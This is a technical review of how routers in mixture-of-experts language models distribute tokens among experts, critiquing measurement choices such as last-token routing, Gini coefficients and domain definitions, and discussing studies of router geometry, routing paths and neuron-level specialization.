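The researchers used MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and grouped the subjects into nine domains, such as mathematics, chemistry, humanities, and business and law. They tested OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which also has two shared experts. For each question, they recorded the probability the router assigned to each expert in each layer, by default at the last token of the prompt. They then averaged these probabilities over the questions in each domain to get each expert's contribution to that domain.

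Next they checked whether routing was more similar for questions from the same domain than for questions from different domains, and kept only domains that were distinct enough. In doing so, they already assumed that routing depends somewhat on the domain. Their example statistics cover all nine domains, so all nine seem to have passed.

For each domain they then took the $k$ experts with the largest contributions, where $k$ is the number the model uses per token. They compared the sets $A$ and $B$ for two domains with the Jaccard similarity, the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in either:

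$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The average was about 0.87 in all three models, so two domains typically share seven or eight of their eight experts. Two random sets of eight from 64 would share one on average. The lowest value for any layer was 0.80 in OLMoE, 0.71 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 0.53 in Qwen3.

To measure concentration, they averaged each expert's contribution over the domains and computed the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income:

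$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} |c_i - c_j|}{2N \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i}$$

Here $c_i$ is the average contribution of expert $i$ and $N$ is the number of experts. The coefficient is 0 if all experts contribute equally and approaches 1 if one expert in a large layer contributes everything. The three models scored between 0.90 and 0.95.

Finally, they identified the committee in each layer. To be a candidate, an expert had to be among the top $k$ in more than 80% of the domains, or at least eight of the nine. They kept the candidates with the best combinations of high average rank and low variation in rank. The committees had one to five members. In layer 19 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four experts accounted for 70.5% of the total routing weight.

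The team looked at individual tokens to see what the committees do. Words such as "the", "in", "Which" and "Suppose" went to committee experts across domains, while chemical symbols and financial jargon were spread over many experts. They concluded that the committees handle grammar and the framing of a problem, and that other experts handle domain knowledge.

### What the last token can and cannot show

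The main difficulty is the choice of token. Wang, Xu and colleagues do not state their prompt format, but MMLU prompts commonly end with "Answer:". If theirs did too, the last token was the same colon in every domain, and the high overlap may show only that the model routes that colon to much the same experts in chemistry as in law.

Even if the prompts ended differently, the model had just processed a multiple-choice question each time and was about to answer it, usually with one of four letters. In OLMoE's later layers, routing depends more on the token the model is about to predict than on the one it has just processed. Overlap at this position would therefore likely be high even if routing differed greatly in the middle of a question, where the text is about enzymes or contracts.

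The Gini coefficients add little to this. Suppose a layer gives all its weight to the same $k$ experts for every question, in equal amounts $c$. In the numerator, each of the $k$ experts differs by $c$ from each of the $N-k$ unused ones, and the formula counts every pair twice, so

$$G = \frac{2k(N-k)\,c}{2N \cdot kc} = 1 - \frac{k}{N}$$

The scores that Wang, Xu and colleagues found are only slightly above this value.

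| Model | Experts used per token | Mean overlap between domains | Gini coefficient | Gini if the same $k$ experts share equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 0.874 | 0.896 | 0.875 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 of 64 | 0.867 | 0.921 | 0.906 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 0.867 | 0.947 | 0.938 |

So the coefficients mostly reflect the overlap, since the models use nearly the same $k$ experts each time at this position. The team interpreted Qwen3's higher score as a sign that a few experts dominate more when the pool is larger. But the formula gives a higher value for 8 of 128 experts than for 8 of 64 anyway, and Qwen3's score exceeds its formula value by less than any other model's does.

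The committees' shares of the routing weight are also unsurprising. In layer 19 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the committee's four experts have 70.5% of the weight, close to the 66.7% that four of six equally weighted experts would have. In layer 8 of OLMoE, the committee's two experts have 29.7%, compared with 25% for two of eight equally weighted experts.

A model can also use its experts evenly over whole texts while relying heavily on a few at one position. Suppose prompts are 100 tokens long, the last token always goes to the same eight of 64 experts, and the other 99 are spread evenly across all 64. Each of the eight then processes 13.4% of all tokens and each of the others 12.4%. The Gini coefficient would be 0.875 at the last token but close to 0 over the whole text.

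Muennighoff and colleagues counted all tokens of ordinary web text and found fairly balanced use of experts in OLMoE, the same model that shows concentration at the last token. That concentration is therefore poor support for a further claim by Wang, Xu and colleagues that load balancing may work against the way models naturally develop.

Their observations about individual tokens have a different weakness, because they recorded a link between a token and an expert only if it recurred in at least three of the nine domains. "The" can easily meet that condition, but the name of an enzyme may occur in only one or two domains, so it could fail even if it always went to the same expert. The method would therefore tend to find consistent links for common words and not for technical ones, whether or not the router treated them differently.

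### Two further tests

The version of the study published at the ACL conference in July 2026 adds two tests to the January version. One repeats the search for committees in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, using 1,000 web texts in ten languages, grouped into four sets, instead of multiple-choice questions. The team still found committees of one to four experts, with between 12% and 66% of the routing weight in the layers they list.

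But the members were mostly different. Only eight of the 28 committee members on web text in those layers were also on the MMLU committee for the same layer. We would expect about one by chance, so a few experts do seem to be important for both kinds of text. The other 20 were on a committee only for web text, which is hard to reconcile with a single standing committee. Membership also depends on the number of experts in use. When the team reduced that number from eight to six in OLMoE, only 39% of the original members remained.

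In the second test, Wang, Xu and colleagues suppressed the committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time and asked the MMLU questions again. The share of correct answers fell from 39% to between 3% and 19%, depending on the layer, and the share of questions with no answer rose from 3% to at least 33%. The committee matters for answering these questions, but suppressing any heavily used group of experts might do similar damage. They acknowledge that they did not systematically compare these results with suppressing random experts or other experts that are used equally often.

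With the committee in layer 26 suppressed, the model still answered 62% of the questions, but only about one in 20 of those answers was right, compared with the one in four expected from guessing among four options. The intervention evidently disrupted how the model produces an answer, so the loss of accuracy is a poor measure of lost knowledge or reasoning.

When these models are about to answer a multiple-choice question, they use largely the same experts whatever the subject. This is evidence of shared machinery for answering questions, but it doesn't show that the experts have little specialization while the models read or write about a subject.

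### Measurement choices that change the answer

The same model can look specialized or unspecialized depending on several choices, including the position of the token. The main studies differ in most of these choices.

| Study | Tokens | Measure | Compared with | Domains | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral's developers | All | Counts | Even use | Sources of text | Almost no difference |
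| Muennighoff and colleagues | All | Counts | Even use | Sources of text | Large differences in OLMoE, almost none in Mixtral |
| Lasy and colleagues | All | Counts | The expert's average use | Sources of text | Most experts near average, a few with strong peaks |
| Wang, Xu and colleagues | Last in the prompt, by default | Weights | Other domains | Nine groups of MMLU subjects | High overlap |

Counting every token avoids the problem of the shared colon but can dilute a real effect. If one token in ten in a legal text is a legal term, and only those tokens are routed differently, no expert's share of the text can change by more than ten percentage points. *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?* (2026) scored the tokens in mathematics questions by importance and found that mathematical expressions and key terms scored much higher than the rest. Comparing such tokens separately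 would be more sensitive, but it would also worsen the vocabulary confound.

The same work examined four models and found that experts specializing in mathematics were concentrated in certain layers, while other layers had mostly general experts. Averaging over all layers, or studying only three, can miss these clusters.

Counting how often each expert is used treats a token's lowest-ranked active expert the same as its highest-ranked one, although the lowest-ranked expert may contribute very little. *MoE Lens* found that in DeepSeekMoE, the top-ranked expert's output, combined with the hidden state that bypasses the experts, pointed in nearly the same direction as the result with all six experts. Most of the count may therefore come from experts with little influence. *What Gets Activated* (2026) weighted each expert's use by the router's certainty and reported differences between domains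 in three models, including Mixtral, where plain counts show almost none.

**What baseline.** Muennighoff and colleagues compared an expert's share of a domain with even use, while Lasy and colleagues compared it with the expert's average share across all text. The two measures are closely related, because the ratio that Lasy and colleagues used can be rewritten as

$$\frac{p(D \mid E_i)}{p(D)} = \frac{p(E_i \mid D)}{p(E_i)}$$

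The numerator on the right is OLMoE's domain specialization, and the denominator is the expert's share of all tokens. Suppose an OLMoE expert processes 25% of the tokens in mathematics and 24% of the tokens overall. The ratio is only 1.04, so the expert is used heavily overall and barely more in mathematics. Comparing its 25% with the 12.5% expected under even use would make it look like a specialist. *The Expert Strikes Back* avoids this mistake by giving a score of 0 to any expert whose mix of tokens matches the average for its layer.

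Whether an expert appears specialized can depend on how broad the domains are. An expert used heavily for optics and rarely for mechanics may look average for physics as a whole. The humanities group in the standing-committee study combines history, philosophy, religion and art history, so it could hide such differences. *The Expert Strikes Back* instead divides text into different numbers of clusters, because an expert for a broad topic should stand out even when the clusters are few and large. But very narrow clusters may contain little more than a particular set of words.

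Routing records only which experts a token uses, so it cannot reveal differences inside an expert, whatever domains or baseline a study chooses. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* found that the most relevant neurons within an expert also change with the domain, by more than routing can explain.

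## What information does the router use?

Routing sometimes follows token type and sometimes subject, although the router's only input is the hidden state. The router multiplies this state by a matrix, which limits what routing can depend on and helps explain why researchers have found such different kinds of specialization.

### Routing as a linear map

An expert's score is $r_i = w_i \cdot x$, the dot product of its row $w_i$ in the router's matrix and the hidden state $x$. The dot product multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. For hidden states of a given length, the score is highest when the hidden state points in the same direction as the expert's row.

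For example, suppose a layer has two experts, $k = 1$ and hidden states with two entries. The first entry is 5 for every token, and the second is 1 for token A and -1 for token B. The table gives the scores of experts 1 and 2 under two possible routers.

| Rows of the router's matrix | Scores for A = (5, 1) | Scores for B = (5, -1) |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) and (1, -1) | 16 and 4 | 14 and 6 |
| (2, 1) and (2, -1) | 11 and 9 | 9 and 11 |

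The first router sends both tokens to expert 1. The entry A and B share adds 15 to expert 1's score and only 5 to expert 2's, which outweighs the difference between the tokens. With the second router, the shared entry adds 10 to both scores, so only the other entry affects the choice, and the tokens go to different experts.

Adding the same amount $c$ to every score doesn't change the routing probabilities either, because the extra factor cancels in the softmax:

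$$\frac{e^{r_i + c}}{\sum_j e^{r_j + c}} = \frac{e^c\,e^{r_i}}{e^c \sum_j e^{r_j}} = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}}$$

Scores of 11 and 9 therefore give the same probabilities as scores of 1 and -1, about 0.88 and 0.12.

### Two propositions

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, prove two propositions about such routers. The first limits how much the scores of two tokens can differ. For hidden states $x$ and $x'$,

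$$\|W_r x - W_r x'\| \;\le\; \|W_r \Pi\|\,\|\Pi(x - x')\| + \|W_r (I - \Pi)(x - x')\|$$

The double bars give the length of a vector or, for a matrix, the most it can stretch any vector. $\Pi$ keeps the part of a vector that lies along the main directions of the data, and $I - \Pi$ keeps the rest. The proof splits $x - x'$ into these two parts, applies the router to each, and uses the fact that the length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths. If nearly all the variation in the data lies along the main directions, the last term is negligible, and similar hidden states must get similar scores.

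The inequality sets only an upper limit on the difference between scores, so very different hidden states may get very different scores or nearly the same ones. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found this pattern in the middle layers of five models. For every pair of tokens in 16 web texts, they plotted the distance between the hidden states against the distance between the scores. The points formed a triangle because pairs with similar hidden states always had similar scores, while the other pairs varied widely. Similar hidden states are sufficient for similar scores but not necessary, although the team describes them as both.

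A small change in the router's scores can change which experts it selects. If a model uses eight experts per token and the eighth and ninth are nearly tied, a tiny change in the hidden state can swap them. In one experiment, hidden states with 2,048 entries were reduced to their 1,200 main directions. The top-ranked expert usually stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked expert changed for more than 40% of tokens.

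The second proposition concerns load balancing. Suppose that each token's hidden state is $x_t = \mu + \xi_t$, where $\mu$ is the same for all tokens and the $\xi_t$ average to zero. A simplified balancing loss measures how far the average routing probabilities are from an even split between $N$ experts:

$$L = \Big\| \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{softmax}(W_r x_t) - \frac{1}{N}\mathbf{1} \Big\|^2$$

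Here $T$ is the number of tokens and $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. If the scores are small, each probability is approximately $1/N + (r_i - \bar r)/N$, where $\bar r$ is the average of the token's scores. Averaging over tokens cancels the $\xi_t$, which leaves

$$L \approx \frac{1}{N^2} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big( w_i \cdot \mu - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j \cdot \mu \Big)^2$$

This is zero only if $\mu$ adds the same amount to every expert's score. In the example, $\mu$ is (5, 0), and training on this loss would make the first router more like the second. Load balancing thus makes the router ignore whatever all tokens have in common. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suggest that this may be why balancing within small batches weakens specialization, since what the tokens have in common differs from one small batch to the next.

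The derivation leaves out the main training objective, so the researchers expect only a partial effect in real models. In gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with a balancing loss, the hidden states of tokens in a text become more alike with depth. After layer 11, however, the router's scores do not become much more alike, and the router responds only weakly to the direction the hidden states share. Trinity-Mini, whose developers balanced it without such a loss, has no sign of this suppression. But its hidden states don't become more alike with depth, and it was trained with a different optimizer (the procedure that updates the parameters), so the comparison cannot establish that the balancing loss caused the suppression in gpt-oss-20b.

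### The same word in different contexts

A hidden state carries information about both the token and its context, so the propositions do not show whether the token or the context matters more for routing. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick put the word "apple" into an everyday text and a programming text and compared the experts that gpt-oss-20b chose for it. The two sets of experts overlapped heavily in the first layer and less in later layers. They found a similar result for a six-token sentence in an everyday context and a medical one.

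Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*, tested many more words. They took about 1,000 pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "carry" in "you must carry your camping gear" and "sound carries well over water". In some pairs the word has the same sense, and in others it has different senses. They asked each of six models to define the word in its context and began the model's answer themselves, ending with the word in question. They then counted how many experts the two prompts had in common in each layer and corrected for chance:

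$$\text{score} = \frac{o - k^2/N}{k - k^2/N}$$

Here $o$ is the number of experts the two prompts have in common, and $k^2/N$ is the number expected if experts were picked at random. DeepSeek-R1 uses 8 of 256 routed experts, so random choice would give an overlap of 0.25 on average. If two prompts had six experts in common, the score would be 5.75/7.75, or about 0.74.

In all six models, the chosen experts overlapped more when the word had the same sense. In a second test, Olson and colleagues kept the sentence and changed the word. For example, they replaced "glorious" in "My last show was glorious!" with either the near-synonym "splendid" or a word with a different meaning, "notable". Again, words with similar meanings shared more experts in every model.

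Averaged over layers, same-sense and different-sense pairs differed by only a few hundredths on a scale where 1 means identical experts. The difference was larger in the middle layers, most clearly in DeepSeek-R1. Sentences that use a word in the same sense also tend to be about similar things, so the first test may partly measure topic similarity, but even then routing depended on more than the token.

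In *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation*, Hayashi, Mukunoki and colleagues (2026) measured how the router's reliance on the token versus its context changes with depth. They had Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which uses 8 of 256 routed experts, write 851 versions of a sorting function in C. They aligned versions that differed only in comments and spacing, and compared the experts used at matching positions by Jaccard similarity. Experts chosen at random would have a similarity of about 0.016.

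| Layer | Both versions have the same token | The versions have different tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.828 | 0.087 |
| 8 | 0.664 | 0.177 |
| 14 | 0.618 | 0.223 |
| 26 | 0.575 | 0.194 |
| 34 | 0.666 | 0.116 |

Between the first layer and the middle of the network, identical tokens come to share fewer experts, while different tokens in similar contexts share more. Hayashi and colleagues conclude that token identity dominates routing at first and context dominates in the middle layers. Their claim about the middle layers is too strong, because identical tokens still shared about six of their eight experts at layer 14, compared with about three for different tokens.

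The contexts were also nearly the same, which keeps the overlap for identical tokens high. In 20 pairs of programs that split at a known point, the similarity for identical tokens fell from 0.578 just after the split to 0.294 after 200 more tokens. By then, even within one short programming task, a token shared fewer than half of its experts with the same token in the other version.

Vocabulary does not fully explain why the most relevant neurons inside an expert differ between domains. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* compared only token types that occur in every domain and found that these neurons still changed with the domain. The test covered only 6 to 11 token types, which made up 9 to 16% of the text.

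Depth therefore explains part of the conflict with OpenMoE, where tokens went to the same experts in almost any context, since Hayashi and colleagues note that this finding came from a single layer. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick blame insufficient training instead. Their explanation is plausible, because a model has to learn to use context before its router can respond to it, but they did not test it by following a model through training. Neither explanation accounts for all the differences between models. Lasy and colleagues found that token type predicted routing better in a late layer of OLMoE than in any layer they reported for gpt-oss-20b.

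### How routers and experts come to match

Because each score is a dot product, the router also learns in a simple way. If raising expert $i$'s score slightly changes the loss at a rate $\gamma$, the gradient for the expert's row in the router is $\gamma$ times the token's hidden state. The expert's own first matrices, $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$, also consist of rows that form dot products with the hidden state. For one such row $u$, with its own rate $\delta$,

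$$\nabla_{w_i} L = \gamma\,x, \qquad \nabla_{u} L = \delta\,x$$

*Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva, 2026) describes a "geometric coupling" between the router and its experts. Each time an expert processes a token, training adds multiples of the token's vector to the expert's row in the router and to the rows inside the expert. Over time, both become weighted sums of the vectors of the tokens that the expert has processed. The weights differ and can have opposite signs, and common optimizers rescale the updates, so the router row and the expert's rows need not point in the same direction.

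In their analysis, an expert that does not process a token gets no update from it. This is exactly true if the model applies softmax only to the chosen experts' scores. OLMoE applies softmax to all the experts' scores before choosing among them, so every score affects the chosen experts' probabilities, and the router's rows for the other experts also change.

Ahrac and colleagues looked for the coupling in trained models by running 1,000 Wikipedia titles through OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They measured how strongly each expert responded to a title's last token by the lengths of $W_{\text{gate}}x$ and $W_{\text{up}}x$. Among the experts that each router chose, those with higher router scores responded more strongly. The difference between chosen and unchosen experts was less consistent. In OLMoE, the chosen experts responded more strongly on both measures in all 16 layers.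 In Qwen3, they did so on the gate measure in all 48 layers but on the up measure in only 13. In DeepSeek, they did so on the up measure in 39 of 40 layers but on the gate measure in only 22.

An intervention on OLMoE gave stronger evidence that experts use the same information that led the router to choose them. In one layer at a time, it kept the routing fixed but removed the part of each chosen expert's input that lies along that expert's row in the router. In 15 of the 16 layers, this raised the loss by 1.6 to 54 times the median increase from removing each of 32 perpendicular directions. In layer 13, it slightly lowered the loss.

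Ahrac and colleagues also argue that balancing losses damage the coupling. Such a loss adds a multiple of every token's hidden state to every row of the router, whichever experts processed the token. They trained two models with a billion parameters on about 50 billion tokens. The first had a balancing loss and a penalty on large scores, while the second kept the load even by adjusting a number added to each expert's score, a method that sends no gradient to the router. They then measured the cosine similarity between the router's rows, which is 1 if two rows point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. In the three layers they examined, the average was 0.63, 0.63 and 0.57 in the first model, and 0.32, 0.18 and 0.13 in the second.

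They interpret this similarity between the router's rows as a loss of information about individual experts, but similar rows can still separate tokens well. In the two-expert example, the second router separates A from B even though its rows have a cosine similarity of 0.6. The first router sends both tokens to the same expert, although its rows are less similar, at 0.45. The part the rows share adds the same amount to every expert's score, so it doesn't affect routing. A better measure would subtract the average row before comparing the rows. The two trained models also predicted text about equally well, with training perplexities of 15.09 and 15.01.

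Ahrac and colleagues replaced the learned router with running averages. Each expert keeps an average of the hidden states it has processed, and a token goes to the experts whose averages are most similar to its hidden state, with a small adjustment for load. Training perplexity rose only from 15.01 to 15.40, and the busiest expert's load was just 3.7% above average. Quality dropped most for rare tokens and for tokens that fell between groups.

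They conclude that learned routers do something similar. This is suggestive, but hash routing, which ignores the hidden state, also performs well, so good performance with one way of dividing the tokens is only weak evidence that learned routers divide them that way.

### The part of the hidden state that routing ignores

Some changes to a hidden state have no effect on any score. If the hidden states in the example had a third entry and both rows of the router had a 0 there, that entry could take any value without changing the routing. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, use this to split every hidden state into two perpendicular parts:

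$$x = x_{\text{vis}} + x_{\text{blind}}, \qquad W_r\,x_{\text{blind}} = 0$$

The visible part of the input, $x_{\text{vis}}$, lies in the space spanned by the rows of the router's matrix, and the invisible part is the rest. This split follows from the matrix, so it requires no training. The chosen experts receive both parts, so information that cannot affect which experts are chosen can still affect their output.

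The visible part is small because it has at most one dimension per expert, which means at most 64 of 2,048 dimensions in OLMoE and 32 of 2,880 in gpt-oss-20b. It may also include directions that add the same amount to every score and so don't affect the choice.

Ye and colleagues applied the split to six models. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict a token's top-ranked expert from one part or the other.

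| Input to the probe | Accuracy for the current layer | Accuracy for the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| Visible part | about 99% | about 35% |
| Invisible part | about 67% | about 65 to 75% |

The part visible to the router determines its scores, so the 99% figure mostly confirms that the split was calculated correctly. The results for the next layer are more informative. Most of what determines the next router's choice is in the part that the current router cannot use, so successive routers respond to different information. The visible part also changes much more from one layer to the next than the invisible part does. On this account, each layer sorts tokens coarsely and in its own way.

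They then measured how much information each part contains about the token's identity, its language and its position in the sequence. In all six models, the invisible part contained more of this information. The difference was largest in the middle layers, where the visible part contained very little of it. They conclude that routing in the middle layers mostly does not depend on these properties.

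The comparison favors the invisible part, which has far more dimensions. A probe given about 2,000 numbers will usually learn more than one given 64, even if the router's directions are not unusual. A fairer test would compare the visible part with the same number of randomly chosen directions. Size cannot explain why the difference changes with depth, though, because each part has about the same number of dimensions in every layer. The change with depth agrees with the overlap measurements in Qwen3.5, where token identity mattered most in the first layer.

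### Paths through several layers

Each layer's choice of expert is coarse, but if layers sort tokens differently, a sequence of choices could identify a narrow group of tokens. Ye and colleagues define a token's path as its top-ranked expert in each of several consecutive layers. They recorded paths through layers 8 to 16 of gpt-oss-20b for about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish. With 32 experts per layer, there are about 35 trillion possible paths through these nine layers.

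Tokens with the same path often had related meanings, even across languages. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words for it. Another had "cholesterol", "sugar", the Spanish word for fat and a Chinese word for blood lipids. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the colon took different paths in the three uses the researchers compared: before a data type in code, before a list, and between hours and minutes. The researchers conclude that individual experts are polysemantic, meaning they respond to unrelated concepts, but that paths are monosemantic.

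Groups this narrow would probably be coherent however they were produced. The team sorted tokens into 32 clusters per layer using the visible part of the hidden state, the invisible part or the whole, then grouped tokens that shared a cluster in all nine layers. At least 95% of the groups they sampled were interpretable in all three cases, but the variety of tokens differed. Ten tokens from a group included on average 4.3 different token types for the visible part, 1.1 for the invisible part and 1.4 for the whole. Groups based on the invisible part or the whole were thus mostly repetitions of one token, while those based on the visible part contained different words with something in common. This variety is the better evidence that middle-layer routing follows meaning or function.

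*Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues, 2026) found groups that were more grammatical in smaller models trained for the study. Some paths mainly processed punctuation, and others processed people's names, verbs such as "said" and "explained", or expressions of time. The difference may arise partly because the study followed tokens through all 24 layers, including the early ones, where token identity matters most.

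They report that tokens concentrate in a small fraction of the possible paths, but with 16 experts per layer there are about $10^{29}$ possible paths, far more than any text has tokens. In a normally trained model, the entropy of the paths was 22.2 bits, measured on about 7 million tokens. It would have been about 22.7 bits if every token had taken its own path. Most complete paths must therefore have been rare, and the interpretable ones are the exceptions that occurred often.

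A model also doesn't seem to need so many paths. Gu and colleagues tested a variant in which neighbouring layers share a router. Early in training, they restricted it to its 500 most common paths. Its average score on standard tests was 48.9%, compared with 48.7% without the restriction. The score was 48.2% with 100 paths and 46.2% with ten. A path can therefore be a good label for a token's meaning even if the exact path has little effect on what the model can do.

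There is also strong evidence that routing preserves token identity. In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) trained a model to reconstruct 32-token passages using only the record of which experts processed each token. It recovered 91.2% of the tokens, compared with 63.1% for a simpler network.

This is consistent with the finding that middle-layer routers respond little to token identity. The first and last layers can supply much of the information about a token's identity, and many coarse routing choices together can identify a word even if none does so alone. A model that reconstructs whole passages can also use patterns in which words usually occur together. Token-level accounts are therefore right that a token's identity clearly affects its routing, but wrong if they imply that it is the only influence or that it matters equally at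 every depth.

### Is it only geometry?

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick call expert specialization a myth because they think routing reflects the arrangement of hidden states and not necessarily domain expertise. They add that the resulting patterns are often hard for people to interpret.

Their main example uses solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems, written by 60 models. They ran each solution through three mixture-of-experts models and found the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80% of expert use. The sets overlapped by only about 60% for two models' solutions to the same problem, which is no more than for one model's solutions to different problems. The overlap was much higher for repeated solutions to the same problem by the same model.

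Which model wrote a solution affected routing about as much as which problem it solved, presumably because models differ in wording and style. This is a good reason not to expect a separate expert for each mathematical problem, but it is not evidence against experts that specialize in mathematics as a whole, because every text in the comparison was mathematical.

Two more of their examples compare reading a prompt with writing an answer. In Ling-mini, pairs of prompts led to nearly identical expert use, but for some pairs it diverged sharply once the model began to answer. The later layers of gpt-oss-20b used almost the same experts to read a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon, and the difference appeared only as the model wrote its answer to the question. The team suspects that expert use was so similar during reading because the last layers were already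 preparing the first words of the answer, which are similar for every prompt. ERNIE-4.5, a non-reasoning model, did not show a comparable overlap. These results suggest that late routing may depend more on what the model is about to write than on the subject of the prompt, and that measurements on prompts alone can miss specialization.

The geometric explanation is compatible with specialization. A router that uses only the hidden state, linear or not, can only choose experts by differences between hidden states. If texts about mathematics have similar hidden states, the router will tend to send them to similar experts, and those experts will be selective for mathematics. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick give this explanation themselves. They compared 100 web texts with 100 mathematical ones and found that texts with more similar hidden states used more similar experts. Two texts from the same collection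 also had more similar hidden states than two from different collections.

The geometric account rules out a router that recognizes subjects independently of the hidden state. Under this account, there is also no reason to expect the router's divisions to match school subjects, because training arranges hidden states to predict text.

The evidence does not establish that specialization comes from the hidden states rather than the routing architecture. Gradients flow back through the routing weights into the hidden states, so training with a router may change how the model arranges them. The geometric coupling also influences them, because each expert learns from the tokens it receives and its outputs shape the hidden states in later layers. Training a dense model on the same data and checking whether its hidden states form the same groups would help separate these effects.

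## What does a single expert do?

An expert's neurons determine what it adds to the hidden states of the tokens the router sends it. An OLMoE expert has 1,024 neurons, enough to perform many separate functions. Three studies from 2026 looked inside experts and reached different conclusions. One found that an expert performs a narrow operation, and another that it responds to a collection of unrelated features. The third found that specialization by domain was clearest in sets of neurons that span multiple experts.

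### Comparing expert neurons with dense ones

A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons if each concept uses a combination of neurons and each neuron takes part in several combinations. Researchers call this superposition, and it makes neurons polysemantic. In a mixture-of-experts model, a neuron processes only the tokens that reach its expert, so fewer concepts may need to share it.

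*The Expert Strikes Back* tested this idea with sparse probing. A sparse probe is a classifier that may use only a few neurons to predict whether a token has some property, such as being a verb. For each neuron $j$ with value $h_j$, the team computed how much its average differs between tokens with and without the property:

$$a_j = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[h_j \mid \text{yes}] - \mathbb{E}[h_j \mid \text{no}]\,\big|$$

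They then trained the probe on the $m$ neurons with the largest differences, for $m$ from 1 to 64. If the probe does as well with one neuron as with 64, that neuron represents the property cleanly, but if it needs many neurons, the property is spread across them.

The score was F1, which combines precision $P$, the share of the probe's positive predictions that are right, with recall $R$, the share of true cases that it finds:

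$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The test covered 58 properties: 16 parts of speech, 12 LaTeX elements, 20 code elements and 10 spelling features, such as containing a digit. The team compared six mixture-of-experts models with six dense ones, matching them by active parameters where they could. For each property, they trained a probe in every layer of the dense models and in every expert of the mixture-of-experts models, then reported the best result.

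Expert neurons did better in nearly every comparison, and their advantage was largest when the probe could use only one neuron. OLMoE also beat OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same family with about as many total parameters, so total parameter count does not explain the result. Scores tended to be higher in models that use a smaller fraction of their experts. For example, Mixtral, which uses 2 of 8, scored below Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of 128.

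The search favours experts, though, because it draws more candidates from them. With $m = 1$, the method selects one neuron from each dense layer or each expert and uses the best one's score, so OLMo-7B has 32 candidates and OLMoE has 1,024. The best of 1,024 will usually score higher than the best of 32 even if the neurons are equally clean. The trend among mixture-of-experts models has the same problem, because Mixtral has 256 candidates and Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144. Dividing each dense layer at random into 64 groups and probing every group would show how much of the gap this explains.

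The tokens differ as well. The team began with 5,000 tokens per property, half of which had the property, but tested each expert only on the tokens routed to it. This makes sense because an expert never processes the others, but it can make the split uneven. If 90% of the tokens that reach an expert are verbs, a probe that always predicts "verb" has a precision of 0.9, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.95 without using any neuron.

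A high score also does not prove that a neuron has only one meaning. The LaTeX examples all came from arXiv papers and the code examples from GitHub, so a neuron that detects fractions in papers could respond to something unrelated in novels. The results support only the claim that, for most of these properties, some expert has a neuron that cleanly separates tokens with the property from the other tokens that expert receives.

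### Experts as narrow tasks

The same team then tried to describe whole experts. They measured an expert's contribution to a token as the length of its output multiplied by its routing weight, $p_i \,\|E_i(x)\|$. They ran two million tokens through each model in snippets of 32 tokens and, for each expert, kept the 40 snippets in which it made its largest contributions. They gave 20 of these to Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, along with the words that the expert's output made more likely, and had it write a one-sentence label for the expert.

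Researchers tested labels for nearly 1,100 experts in OLMoE, ERNIE-4.5 and Qwen3-30B-A3B. For each label, they gave a language model ten of the expert's remaining snippets and ten from other experts in the same layer, and asked which ones fitted the label. Most labels had an F1 score above 0.8. Answering "yes" every time would score 0.67, because half of the snippets came from the labelled expert.

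Many of the labels describe small operations. One expert in OLMoE's second layer continues chemical and biological words after fragments such as "amine". An expert in a middle layer of ERNIE responds to conjunctions and promotes likely continuations, such as "like" after "boots and the". Some labels name a subject. For example, an expert in an early layer of OLMoE works mostly on patents and legal documents, and the team calls it close to a domain expert.

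They also compared what experts receive with what they promote. They grouped the vocabulary into clusters of similar tokens and computed each expert's distribution $P$ over the clusters and the layer's average distribution $Q$. The specialization score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common:

$$S = \tfrac12 \sum_c P(c)\log_2\frac{P(c)}{M(c)} + \tfrac12 \sum_c Q(c)\log_2\frac{Q(c)}{M(c)}, \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q)$$

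The input score uses the tokens routed to the expert, and the output score uses the tokens that its output promotes most. The table gives both scores for three experts in OLMoE, with the vocabulary divided into 10 or 5,000 clusters.

| Expert's label | Input, 10 clusters | Input, 5,000 clusters | Output, 10 clusters | Output, 5,000 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing brackets in LaTeX (layer 15) | 0.012 | 0.065 | 0.049 | 0.349 |
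| Rules of role-playing games (layer 14) | 0.028 | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.417 |
| Asian and African names (layer 9) | 0.112 | 0.176 | 0.033 | 0.130 |

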